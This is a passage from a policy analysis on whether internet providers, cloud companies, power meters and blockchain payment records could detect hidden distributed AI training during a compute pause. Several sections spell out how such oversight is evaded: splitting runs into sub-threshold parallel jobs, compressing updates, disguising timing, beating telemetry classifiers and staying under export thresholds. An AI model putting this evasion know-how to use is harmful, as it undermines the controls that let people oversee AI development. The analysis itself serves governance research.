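Suppose that a country has 100 million lines and that a detector catches 99% of training nodes while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all other lines. This is generous, since simply flagging everyone above 5 TB a month would catch more than twice that share of OpenVault's innocent subscribers. If L is the number of lines, N the number of nodes, s the share of nodes caught and f the false positive rate, then

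share of flags that are right = N × s ÷ (N × s + (L − N) × f)

There are about 100,000 false flags whatever the size of the run, but the number of true flags depends on the number of nodes. The node counts below, except for the round figure of 1,000, come from Rahman's cheapest ways to reach each level of computing with sites under the 16-H100 limit.

| Run | Nodes | Nodes flagged | Innocent lines flagged | Flags that are right |
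|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 2 | 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 34 | 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Round figure | 1,000 | 990 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 4,659 | 100,000 | 1 in 22 |

The smallest run in the table is the hardest to find, and it is the one that would break the ban in the MIRI agreement. If a run used 34 nodes, the detector could wrongly flag only about one line in three million for half of its flags to be right. With two nodes, it could wrongly flag only one in 50 million.

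One way to reduce false flags is to search fewer lines. If investigators could narrow the search to a million business lines at sites with enough electrical power for a node, the detector would raise about 1,000 false flags, and with 34 nodes, about one flag in 31 would identify a real node. But the remaining businesses would also be those that move the most data, so the false positive rate would probably rise.

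Another option is to add a second test. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about one in four of the lines that failed both tests would belong to a node in the 34-node run. Two tests of the same traffic would rarely be independent, though. A company that copies its databases to another city every half hour would fail a test for volume and probably one for rhythm too. A second test based on something else, such as purchases of chips, would help more.

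It may also be unnecessary to catch most of the nodes. Rahman argues that physically inspecting a single node can yield evidence that exposes the rest of the operation. Investigators could then make the detector much stricter. Suppose it caught only 10% of nodes but wrongly flagged just one line in a million. It would raise 100 false flags, and its chance of catching at least one node in a run of 34 would be

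1 − 0.9^34 = 97%

This is much more encouraging, and a team of inspectors could visit 100 sites. However, the calculation assumes that each node's chance of being caught is independent of the others'. In practice the nodes would run the same software with the same settings, so a detector that missed one would probably miss them all. Even if the chances were independent, the detector would catch at least one node of a two-node run only 19% of the time.

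### China's search for cryptocurrency miners

China has tried a search of this kind on a large scale. Its authorities began to close cryptocurrency mines in the first half of 2021. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that in September the country's economic planning agency issued a notice strictly prohibiting new mining projects, mainly to save energy and cut emissions. The provinces turned to network records to find small mines in offices, universities and homes, which were not as easy to find as large ones.

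#### How the authorities traced miners

Most cryptocurrency miners join a pool, which divides the work among them and shares out the earnings. Their computers must stay in contact with the pool's servers, and the big pools' addresses are widely known. According to *China's escalated crypto mining crackdown* (2021), an active miner told the news site The Block that this made miners simple to find, because the authorities only had to ask the three state-owned carriers which customers were connecting to those addresses.

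A photograph that circulated among miners fits this account. It appeared to show part of an official list of addresses in Shanghai, with the pool each one contacted and the currency it was probably mining. Miners also described phone calls from their providers, followed by visits. These are anecdotes, but technical work from the time also supports the account. In *Research on the behavior monitoring of virtual currency mining Trojan* (2022), Zhou, Dong and colleagues, some of them at a state telecommunications institute, studied how to recognise mining software's messages and match traffic against lists of suspect addresses. They applied their results to live networks.

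The search picked up very small operations. According to Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*, the province's telecoms authority found 4,502 addresses that together exchanged 136.77 Mb/s with mining pools. That is about 30 kb/s per address, one four-hundredth of what a Covenant peer uploaded on average and too little for any test for heavy traffic to detect.

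These miners were small, judging by their electricity use. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported that the Jiangsu addresses together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 11 megawatts. It also reported that Inner Mongolia, a centre of large-scale mining, had closed 45 projects in nine months and expected to save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year. An average project there would have used about 17 megawatts, more than all 4,502 addresses in Jiangsu combined. Network records therefore revealed mining sites too small to show up in other ways, and a pause would need them to do roughly the same for training sites.

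#### How often the flags were right

Neighbouring Zhejiang inspected some of the sites it had flagged, and the results give an idea of how accurate the flags were. Forkast reported that the province identified 4,699 addresses in July 2021, of which 183 belonged to 78 state-owned bodies. Inspectors made surprise visits to 20 of these bodies and found that 14 were mining deliberately. Over the whole campaign they found 34 bodies that had mined deliberately and 32 whose computers were mining because intruders had infected them. CoinDesk (2021) instead reported 184 addresses at 77 public bodies, and said that the province's telecoms authority took part in the inspections.

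If the 66 bodies in the campaign's results were all among the 78 flagged, the search was right about mining in at least 66 of 78 cases (85%). It was much less reliable at identifying who was responsible, because nearly half of the 66 were victims. Similarly, Peking University (2021) told its departments that November that most of the machines the authorities had flagged were infected. A detector for training would probably flag fewer victims, since most owners would notice a stranger using their sixteen H100s. But the account might be in the name of a landlord or hosting company that did not know what its tenant was running.

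#### How much mining came back

Mining continued despite the search. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360, cited by Forkast, was still detecting an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, two months after the notice.

Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) estimated China's share of Bitcoin mining at zero in July and August 2021, 22% in September and 21% in January 2022. The researchers doubted that miners could have built so much hidden capacity within a month. They thought it more likely that many had kept mining throughout and disguised their location, distorting the estimates, which rely on the locations that mining pools record. So the ban probably never reduced Chinese mining to zero.

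Mining in China has persisted since then. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) estimated the country's share of worldwide mining at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025. In the later *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) estimated it at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026, which still made China the third-largest mining country. Although the share has fallen, the worldwide total has grown so much that China's miners now do nearly three times as many calculations a second as in January 2022. The comparison is rough because Hashrate Index combines pool data with machine sales and other information, and newer machines do more calculations for the same electricity.

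These figures don't show that network monitoring failed, because local officials may have found some of the miners and left them alone. A November 2025 Reuters report, republished by GulfBase (2025), attributed the revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some provinces. Enforcement still has some effect where officials pursue it. Philpot attributes an 8% fall in China's mining over the past year to a crackdown in Xinjiang, though a slump in Bitcoin's price was also driving miners out of business in many countries.

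#### What carries over to training

The Chinese authorities had two advantages they would lack when searching for a closed training run. They knew which addresses to look for, because miners depend on public pools. A closed run has no public meeting point, and its operator can choose servers that nobody has linked to training. Mining was also common. If the 109,000 addresses that Qihoo 360 counted were spread among 100 million lines, about half the lines flagged by the imaginary detector, with its 0.1% false positive rate, would really be mining. For a training run of 34 nodes, only about one flagged line in 3,000 would belong to the run.

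In other ways, training is easier to find than mining. It moves far more data, so volume is a usable clue, and it needs chips that few homes or offices own. Its nodes also depend on one another, whereas miners are connected only through their pool. China could find thousands of miners and leave thousands more at work, but finding one node of a 34-node run would seriously endanger the whole run.

Open runs are closer to mining because they publish instructions for joining, which a provider can use to learn what participants connect to. But the address may not be unique to the run. Cloudflare, which carried Covenant's updates, also serves many other customers, so a list of everyone who contacted it would include most of the country.

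### How much provider monitoring could add

Rahman advises against monitoring by internet providers. He rates its effectiveness as "very low" against both governments and everyone else, the lowest rating he gives any countermeasure. He notes that a run can pass 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mb/s of traffic at each site, while the average US connection offers 310 Mb/s down and 57 Mb/s up.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because it sets the speed a node would use against the speed a household could use, and most connections are idle most of the time. A line carrying 40 Mb/s around the clock would move about 13 TB a month, 18 times the total for OpenVault's average customer. The figures show that limiting speeds to ordinary levels would not keep training off the network, but they do not show that the traffic would go unnoticed.

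Rahman's better argument is that a capable operator can disguise the timing and routing of the traffic without slowing the training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also think that operators could probably mask their communication patterns. They point to the long gaps between INTELLECT-1's exchanges, which an operator could make longer. The number of bytes sent is harder to disguise, so volume would remain the most dependable clue, but film studios and backup services also send large volumes of data.

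Rahman's low rating against governments is hard to dispute. In China, the state owned the carriers and wanted to find the miners. But a government hiding a training run from its treaty partners would have the carriers' help, and foreign observers would see only the traffic that crossed the border.

Whether internet providers could recognise private operators' traffic is more debatable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists monitoring by internet providers among the possible responses to distributed training, but concedes that competent adversaries might be able to subvert it. The Chinese miners are evidence that not every operator is competent. During a national crackdown, they mined on the networks of state-owned bodies and connected directly to well-known pools.

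They also had little to lose, since many were using a few graphics cards or someone else's electricity. A developer who had bought $31 million of hardware for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would have more reason to hide it carefully and more money to do so. Careless operators are more likely near the bottom of the scale, where two sites and $1.6 million are enough to break the MIRI limit, but the base rate is also lowest there.

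Flow records would be more useful once investigators had found one node by other means, such as a tip from an employee. They could then search the addresses that node had exchanged data with, instead of the whole country. Suppose the nodes of a 34-node run connected to one another directly, and the first node's records listed 1,000 addresses that had exchanged large amounts of data with it. The detector that was right once in 3,000 flags would flag all or nearly all of the other 33 nodes and about one innocent address, so about 97% of its flags would be right.

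This would work only if the provider had kept the records, which depends on privacy law and storage. Whether it works also depends on how the run exchanged its updates, since a provider's records of a Covenant peer's traffic would have led only to Cloudflare.

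## Whether cloud companies could spot a run split between them

A cloud company rents out chips in its own data centres, so it knows much more about its customers than an internet provider does. It knows who pays, which chips they rented and for how long, and how much data went in and out of each job (work running on a set of rented machines). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI development took place on rented chips. A few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train large models.

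If cloud companies had to report large training jobs, a developer might split a run into parts that each stay below the reporting threshold, which is called compute structuring. Some bank customers break up large payments for the same reason. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expected compute structuring to follow once cloud companies began to check their customers as banks do.

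### A method for adding the parts together

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could find the parts and add them up. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training jobs.
2. These companies can record each job's chips, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
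3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs to one another or to a regulator.
5. Developers need to finish training within a useful time, about 18 months at most.

The second assumption is close to current practice, because the companies already collect most of these figures for billing and maintenance. The fourth is only partly true today, as Seferis and Fist acknowledge. Because of the fifth, they aim only to ensure that a developer who stays under the thresholds would need at least three years to finish a run, by which time the rest of the field would have moved on. That reasoning is weaker during a pause, because slow runs become worthwhile.

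The method has two steps. First, a classifier checks three properties of a job against fixed thresholds: its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines. It labels the job "training" if all three exceed their thresholds, "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none does. It also labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as such.

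The second algorithm takes all the flagged jobs of one customer and looks for groups that could be parts of one run. It groups jobs that run one after another. It also groups jobs that run at the same time, provided they exchange more than D gigabytes with each other, and finally it tries combinations of both. If a group's jobs perform C₁, C₂, … Cₙ operations over a period t, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection when

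C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ ≥ the legal limit

or

(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) ÷ t ≥ R

where R is a speed too low to finish a frontier model in three or four years.

The speed test works well against a run that someone has cut into consecutive jobs, because each job still uses all the chips and so runs as fast as the whole run would have.

Runs split into parallel jobs are harder to detect. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest that the classifier should flag single jobs from 10^24, so that jobs below the limit can be added together. They don't lower the speed threshold, arguing that speeds don't accumulate across jobs. But the speeds of parallel jobs do accumulate, and their own second algorithm adds them. If a run has enough parallel parts, each part is both too small and too slow for the classifier to flag, so the second algorithm never receives it. The obvious fix is to lower the speed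 threshold for single jobs too, but this would produce more flags.

### What the classifier would flag during a pause

A peer that took part in the Covenant-72B run from start to finish would have done about 3×10^22 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the suggested threshold of 10^24. Its eight chips could fit in a single server, so it might also have had no fast links to other machines. Missing such a peer wouldn't be a failure of the method, because the entire run used less than 10^24 FLOP and would have been legal under a limit of 10^26.

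However, the pause that Scher and colleagues propose has a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the same hundredfold margin would put the classifier's threshold at 10^22 FLOP. A full-time Covenant peer would exceed this, but so would any customer who rented 16 H100s for about a week. The speed threshold would be just as low. Since 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, forcing a developer to take three years means flagging anyone who uses more than about 11, including a customer with two ordinary eight-chip servers.

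Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because so few companies can pay for frontier training that inspectors could investigate every flag. At the scale of training that a pause would restrict, the flagged customers would include start-ups, university groups and firms adapting existing models for their own use. Cloud companies would then face the same base-rate problem as internet providers, though in a smaller population, and would have to rely mainly on the second algorithm to sort the flagged customers.

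### Where to set the data threshold

The second algorithm's treatment of parallel jobs depends on D, which Seferis and Fist propose to set by estimating how much data a conventional run would exchange, then reducing that by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. The number of orders chosen matters a great deal.

Suppose every Covenant peer had rented its machines from a cloud company. Lidin and colleagues report 6,190 rounds of 30 steps each, or 185,700 steps in total. A peer present throughout uploaded 2 GB a round, or about 12.3 TB. An uncompressed gradient for the model's 72.7 billion parameters is 291 GB, so a peer that sent one after every step would have uploaded about 54,000 TB.

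| What the cloud company counts | Amount | D = 54 TB (reduced 1,000-fold) | D = 5.4 TB (reduced 10,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads of a full-time peer | 12.3 TB | Missed | Caught |
| Uploads and downloads of a full-time peer | Over 200 TB | Caught | Caught |
| Uploads of the average peer | At most 4.3 TB | Missed | Missed |
| Uploads and downloads of the average peer | At most about 75 TB | Uncertain | Caught |

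The average peer moved much less data than a full-time one because peers joined and left during the run. At least 70 took part, but only about 24 were active at a time, so the average peer was present for at most about a third of the run. A closed run would probably keep the same nodes throughout, so the first two rows are a better guide to such a run.

If the company counts only uploads, it catches a full-time peer when D is reduced by more than about 4,400-fold, the factor by which Covenant cut its own traffic. A D that catches current runs could therefore miss later ones if developers improve their compression, so the regulator would need to keep revising it.

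Basing D on Covenant also favors the method, because Seferis and Fist would base it on frontier models, which are larger. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 trained for the same number of steps, even a 10,000-fold reduction leaves D at about 50 TB, four times what a full-time Covenant peer uploaded.

A very low D, or one that also counts downloads, would catch more. Covenant lasted about 91 days, so 5.4 TB averages only 5.5 Mb/s. Seferis and Fist expect few innocent matches because an ordinary training job doesn't need to send data outside its data centre, but many jobs do so when their owners keep backups elsewhere. A customer who trained a model of Covenant's size and saved one 16-bit copy a day with another company would upload about 13 TB in 91 days, slightly more than a full-time peer would.

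Those backups strictly fall outside D, which applies to data that jobs exchange with each other, but a company that counts traffic to storage services will include them. It has to count that traffic to catch a run like Covenant, whose peers exchanged everything through Cloudflare's storage. A company that looked only for direct traffic between jobs would have measured zero.

### Whether a customer could disguise a job

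Seferis and Fist argue that disguising training is futile, because a customer can add fake traffic or pointless calculations but can't remove the computing, speed and bandwidth that training needs. A job above a threshold will therefore stay above it whatever the customer adds.

This argument is strong for a run's total computing. It is weaker for bandwidth because the amount training needs can be reduced, as Covenant's 4,400-fold saving shows. It holds for a single job only if nobody splits the job.

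The argument also leaves open how to tell a disguised training job from innocent jobs that exceed the same thresholds, such as weather forecasting, film rendering or running a finished model for its users (inference). Inspectors who couldn't visit every flagged customer would need a more precise test, based on how the chips behave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed such tests in April and found that they had reached 95% accuracy on cooperative users, but that nobody had systematically tried them against people who were hiding something.

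Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published a trial of this kind, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. A classifier trained on these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs. They then alternated for five rounds between finding ways to disguise training and improving the classifier.

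By the end they had 20 families of disguise. To imitate an unseen trick, they trained the classifier on 19 families and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, counting attacks designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers. The classifier detected fewer than 90% of cases in five of the 20 families, and its accuracy on the hardest ones ranged from 43 to 87%. Disguise can therefore work against a test that looks for patterns, even if it can't lower a total. The results are still encouraging for cloud companies, since a training job lasts for weeks and gives them many chances to look. The experiments took about 117 GPU-hours in total, on machines with at most eight chips, so a months-long run may behave differently.

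Even a perfect classifier would only identify which jobs were training, and most training would remain legal during a pause of the kind Scher and colleagues propose. The cloud company would still have to work out which small, lawful-looking jobs were parts of the same run.

### When the parts hardly communicate

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails in one case, when the parts of a run train almost independently and exchange almost no data. Their example is a "mixture of experts", a model made of specialised sections, only a few of which process any given word. In 2024 Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained such sections separately and combined them afterwards. A job that trained a section as large as Covenant-72B and sent it out once, at the end, would upload about 145 GB, less than a thirtieth of the lower D in the table.

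Seferis and Fist doubted that frontier models could be trained in parts that don't communicate until the end, and they had similar doubts about distributed training in general. The experiments they cite used models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Covenant's model was 72 times larger, which removes some of the reason to doubt ordinary distributed training. But its peers exchanged updates 6,190 times, so it provides little evidence about training the parts separately. Seferis and Fist recommend that governments watch for progress on that method and be ready to verify the work in the hardware itself.

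They also expected the regular timing of the exchanges to reveal a distributed run. Newer methods that spread updates evenly over each round weaken that clue for cloud companies as well as internet providers.

### Sharing records between companies

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call it "relatively straightforward" to detect a run split between several data centres of the same company, because that company holds all the records. If the developer uses several companies, each sees only its own share of the run. Heim and colleagues propose a technical system that would let the companies share information without exposing their customers' business, but warn that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them might raise antitrust problems.

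Kryś and colleagues wrote that a company might detect parallel splitting from the volume of data a job sends and the addresses it contacts, but that this would be challenging without information sharing. In 2025 they judged that work on customer identification and job monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk. Their technical disagreement with Seferis and Fist, who called detection "likely feasible", is small, and they recommend Seferis and Fist's method. That method assumes shared reports. Without them, it can detect a developer only if enough of the run stays with one company.

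Shared reports would also have to identify each customer the same way at every company. Seferis and Fist suggest using code numbers instead of legal names to protect privacy, but this works only if a customer has the same number everywhere. Someone must also find out whether two customers with different names have the same owner. Egan and Heim expected each cloud company to catch a single customer posing as several through its normal fraud prevention. They wanted an information-sharing system to catch customers who spread their purchases over several companies.

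An open run would escape this check without any deception, because its participants are different people. The second algorithm examines one customer at a time, so it would never count the Covenant peers together. A regulator could change it to compare all flagged jobs, regardless of owner. A computer could easily check the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 flagged jobs, but the wider comparison would produce more coincidental matches.

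For a run like Covenant, the storage company's records would be the most useful. Cloudflare could see a couple of dozen customers fetching the same set of files every 21 minutes for three months. Seferis and Fist's list of fewer than ten companies includes only those able to train frontier models, so it might not include the storage company.

### Machines that no large cloud company rents out

The assumption of fewer than ten companies fits a frontier run in a single place, which needs many thousands of chips, but a node in a hidden distributed run needs perhaps 16. Rahman prices a node of 16 H100s at about $800,000, including servers and networking, and far more firms can afford to buy and rent out that many. Some marketplaces rent out other people's machines, so the marketplace may know the customer while the machine's owner holds the traffic records. A reporting duty limited to the largest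 companies would miss these nodes, but extending it to every firm with two servers to rent would make it much harder to enforce.

If a developer buys its own chips, there is no cloud company to report the run. Rahman studied this case and so recommends whistleblower protection, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration of clusters by memory as well as computing power instead. Ansari rates cloud companies' records as usable today but notes that they don't cover privately owned machines.

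If a run mixed rented and private nodes, the records would show only the rented part, which might stay under the legal limit. A flagged node could still give investigators a customer's name and a list of addresses to follow up.

Inspectors can install their own instruments in a declared data centre, so they could detect training there even if the developer owns the chips. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, which makes a building's power use rise and fall in a rhythm that a meter can pick up. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, a method that follows this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day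 the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also increased the computing needed for the same result by 93% to 267%.

These results are better than any cloud record offers, but the meter can't find an undeclared site. At a declared one, it can show an inspector that the chips are being used for training, but not whether the job is part of a larger run that includes other sites.

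### The rules on identifying cloud customers

Ansari's review found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers to report their own computing, with no independent technical check. The United States came closest to general identity checks when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

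That same month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which included guidance on identifying customers. The rule told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer with a parent company outside a list of approved countries wanted help training a model advanced enough to fall under export controls. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

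The rule that replaced it covers remote access to chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully use chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop them from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

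According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centre operators therefore have a strong reason to establish the nationality of their customers' owners, but not to check whether customers are training a model, because the licence requirement does not depend on that.

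Like Seferis and Fist's method, the rule does add sites together. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which measures the chips' combined speed, and it applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" that operate as one. Based on a White House estimate quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 12 million units is about 760 advanced chips. Rahman's hidden run of 10^25 FLOP uses 34 sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each, or 544 in all. It would fall below the threshold even if a single Chinese company rented every site and BIS counted them as linked.

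## What payments to hardware providers reveal

The organisers of a closed run can pay for machines by invoice and bank transfer, like any other business, but those of an open run have to pay people they have never met. Covenant-72B's hardware providers received tokens on a public blockchain, so anyone can look up which wallets were paid, how much and when, but not who owns them.

### Why open runs pay on a blockchain

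*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes Gauntlet, the payment system that Covenant later used. Gauntlet is meant to let anyone contribute without approval or identification, which rules out employment contracts and makes bank transfers difficult. Anonymity also makes cheating tempting, since a peer that submits useless work has no reputation to lose. On a blockchain, software can pay each peer according to a published score, and a peer needs only a wallet, which anyone can create without giving a name.

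A blockchain can also save the organisers from having to raise the money to pay hardware providers. Covenant ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that creates new tokens on a fixed schedule. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), 41% of the new tokens go to the "miners" who do the work, 41% to the validators who score it and 18% to the project's owner. The money ultimately comes from investors who buy the tokens.

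Bittensor consists of many "subnets", each with its own task and rules. Covenant used Subnet 3, where a peer went through four steps.

Bittensor's *Mining* guide tells newcomers to use two keys: a coldkey, which controls the money, and a hotkey, which signs routine messages. To register, a newcomer pays a fee from the coldkey, and the hotkey receives a numbered slot on the subnet. By default the fee rises by 26% with each registration and halves about every 72 minutes, so it climbs quickly when many newcomers register at once. A subnet normally has 256 slots, and once they are full, each newcomer replaces the peer that earns least.

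Each peer trains for a round and uploads its update to its own cloud storage. In Gauntlet's first run, each peer also posted the read key for that storage to the blockchain so that the others could find the update.

**Scoring.** The validator takes a sample of text and measures how much the update improves the model:

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the model's prediction error on the sample, θ the current shared model, Δ the peer's update and β a small step size. These scores fluctuate a lot, and in the first run the validator could test only five peers a round. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the peers tested together, and builds a long-term rating for each peer with a system designed for multiplayer games.

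To catch peers that copy others, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text. An honest peer's update should improve the model more on that portion than on random text. Gauntlet keeps a running average of the results of this comparison, which rises towards 1 for honest peers and stays near 0 for copiers. It multiplies each peer's rating by this average. Each time a peer misses the deadline, sends a badly formatted update or falls out of sync with the shared model, this multiplier is cut by a quarter.

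**Payment.** The validator posts each peer's share of the reward on the blockchain. If s is a peer's final score and s(min) the lowest score on the subnet, then

share = (s − s(min))² ÷ (sum of the same quantity for all peers)

A peer's reward is proportional to the square of its margin above the lowest score, so a peer with twice the margin earns four times as much. Bittensor credits rewards about every 72 minutes by default, so one payment would cover three or four of Covenant's 21-minute rounds. Since February 2025, miners have received their subnet's own token. Exchanging it for TAO, Bittensor's main currency, creates another public record.

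### What an outsider can read

Lui and Sun downloaded 6.66 million daily records from a public website, covering every active subnet from March 2023 to February 2025. They found 121,567 wallets, with an average of 55 records each. Each record gives the wallet's stake (the tokens it has committed to the network), reward and performance score.

| | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Coldkey, hotkey and slot number | Name and nationality |
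| Place | An internet address, if the peer publishes one | Street address |
| Time | Dates of registration, payments and transfers | When a peer's machines were running |
| Money | Tokens received and passed on | What the peer spent on chips and power |
| Work | Scores, and in Gauntlet's first run the keys to the updates | Type and number of chips, amount of text processed |

The storage keys may reveal more than the payments do. An investigator with the keys could have downloaded the updates from Gauntlet's first run and measured their size and timing directly, without help from an internet provider. Covenant's peers also shared access to their storage.

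Covenant's developers used the ledger to count their own participants. Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 different slot numbers among the peers whose updates entered the model. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because they tracked only the slots, and a slot can pass to a new owner. But fewer than 70 people or companies may have taken part if some registered several times, which the Gauntlet paper warns is possible.

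The payment rule discourages such splitting. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, an operator who split one peer into halves would receive a quarter of the original payment for each, or half in total. Counting coldkeys would also be a useful check, since one coldkey can register several hotkeys, although one owner can also have several coldkeys.

#### Payments are a poor measure of computing

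Lui and Sun's data suggest that a wallet's earnings are a poor guide to how much training its owner did. Among miners, the correlation between performance score and reward was only 0.1 to 0.3, so performance accounted for at most 9% of the variation in rewards. The correlation between stake and reward was 0.5 to 0.8. These figures cover all of Bittensor's subnets, most of which did not train models, and they predate the change to subnet tokens, so rewards may have tracked performance more closely on Subnet 3 during Covenant's run.

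Even the organisers do not know exactly how much computing each peer does. In Gauntlet's first run, which trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters, peers could process as much text as their machines allowed. Lidin and colleagues estimate the total at between 100 and 200 billion tokens. The run therefore used between 7×10^20 and 1.4×10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This twofold uncertainty would matter for a run close to a legal limit. Covenant's total is better known, but only because its developers published the sizes of the model and its training text.

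### Linking a wallet to its owner

Analysts usually begin by looking for wallets that belong to the same person, a technique called address clustering. It is easiest on Bitcoin, where one payment often combines coins from several addresses. The payer normally needs the keys to all of them, so analysts assume one person owns them all. Bittensor keeps a single balance for each account, so this method does not work there. An analyst would instead trace which account supplied the registration fee and where the earnings went.

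That trail can end at an exchange or other intermediary, which mixes many customers' money. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) proposes to compare how wallets behave instead. It targets people who pose as many users in order to collect free tokens or sway votes. The method turns each wallet's history into a sequence of actions and applies a standard measure, the normalised compression distance:

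distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the size of wallet x's history after compression, and C(xy) is the size of the histories of wallets x and y compressed together. If y's history mostly repeats patterns from x's, it adds little to the compressed size, and the distance is close to 0. Unrelated histories give a distance close to 1.

The result is a list of groups of wallets for an auditor to check, and it could easily mislead on a training subnet. All the peers in a run register the same way and receive rewards on the same schedule, so strangers' wallets would look alike. The error rate would also be hard to measure, because a test needs wallets with known owners, and most peers are anonymous.

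#### Where tokens become money

Peers have to pay for electricity or rented machines, so most will eventually sell their tokens for ordinary money. They usually sell through an exchange, and most large economies require exchanges to verify their customers' identities. The "travel rule", a standard set by the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force, also requires an exchange that sends coins to another exchange to include the names of the payer and the recipient. The exchanges share this information privately, so an outside researcher who follows the ledger cannot see it, but a government with the right legal powers can request it.

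Companies of this kind hold much of the world's cryptocurrency. *Crypto-Microeconomics* (2026) sorted Bitcoin holders into classes and found that services such as exchanges, custodians and payment processors together held most of the coins it observed. The study covers only holders that someone had labeled, and a large exchange is probably easier to label than a private individual, so the true share may be lower.

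TAO also passes through exchanges. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* reports that the exchange Kraken ran the second-largest validator in Bittensor's general staking pool in April 2026. Gaspar works for a trading firm and owns a company that sells Bittensor data, so he gains when more people take an interest in the network, but this ranking comes from public records.

The travel rule does not apply when two people transfer coins directly between their own wallets, and some countries barely enforce it. A peer might also keep its tokens for years as an investment rather than sell them through an exchange. If investigators cannot identify a peer through an exchange, they might be able to do so through its storage company. Covenant's peers had to have storage at Cloudflare, which would normally hold contact and billing details for each account.

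### Covenant's break with Bittensor

In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of a network that was meant to be decentralized. Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. The two men had co-written the Gauntlet paper a year earlier. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported that Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend those payments.

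The quarrel also showed how quickly someone's transfers can be traced on a ledger when their wallets are known. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* matched on-chain records to Dare's wallets and found two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, within hours of the announcement, together worth about $10 million. Dare was easy to trace because he was a public figure and Bittensor records who owns each subnet. Nobody has published a similar account of the peers who trained the model.

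Dare also announced that the company would continue decentralised training elsewhere, so its future payments may appear on another blockchain or on none. Gaspar expects the company to have trouble bringing its miners along, because many of them may be anonymous. The records of Covenant-72B stay on Bittensor, so investigators can still use them if someone finds better ways to identify wallets.

TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reported that Steeves rebuilt the empty Subnet 3 within four days under the name Teutonic, with a different training method. Each miner takes the best model so far, trains it privately without exchanging updates with other miners, and submits the result, which becomes the new best model if it predicts text measurably better. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the first contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026, and 203 of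 its 2,163 challenges succeeded. The strongest model was the 191st winner.

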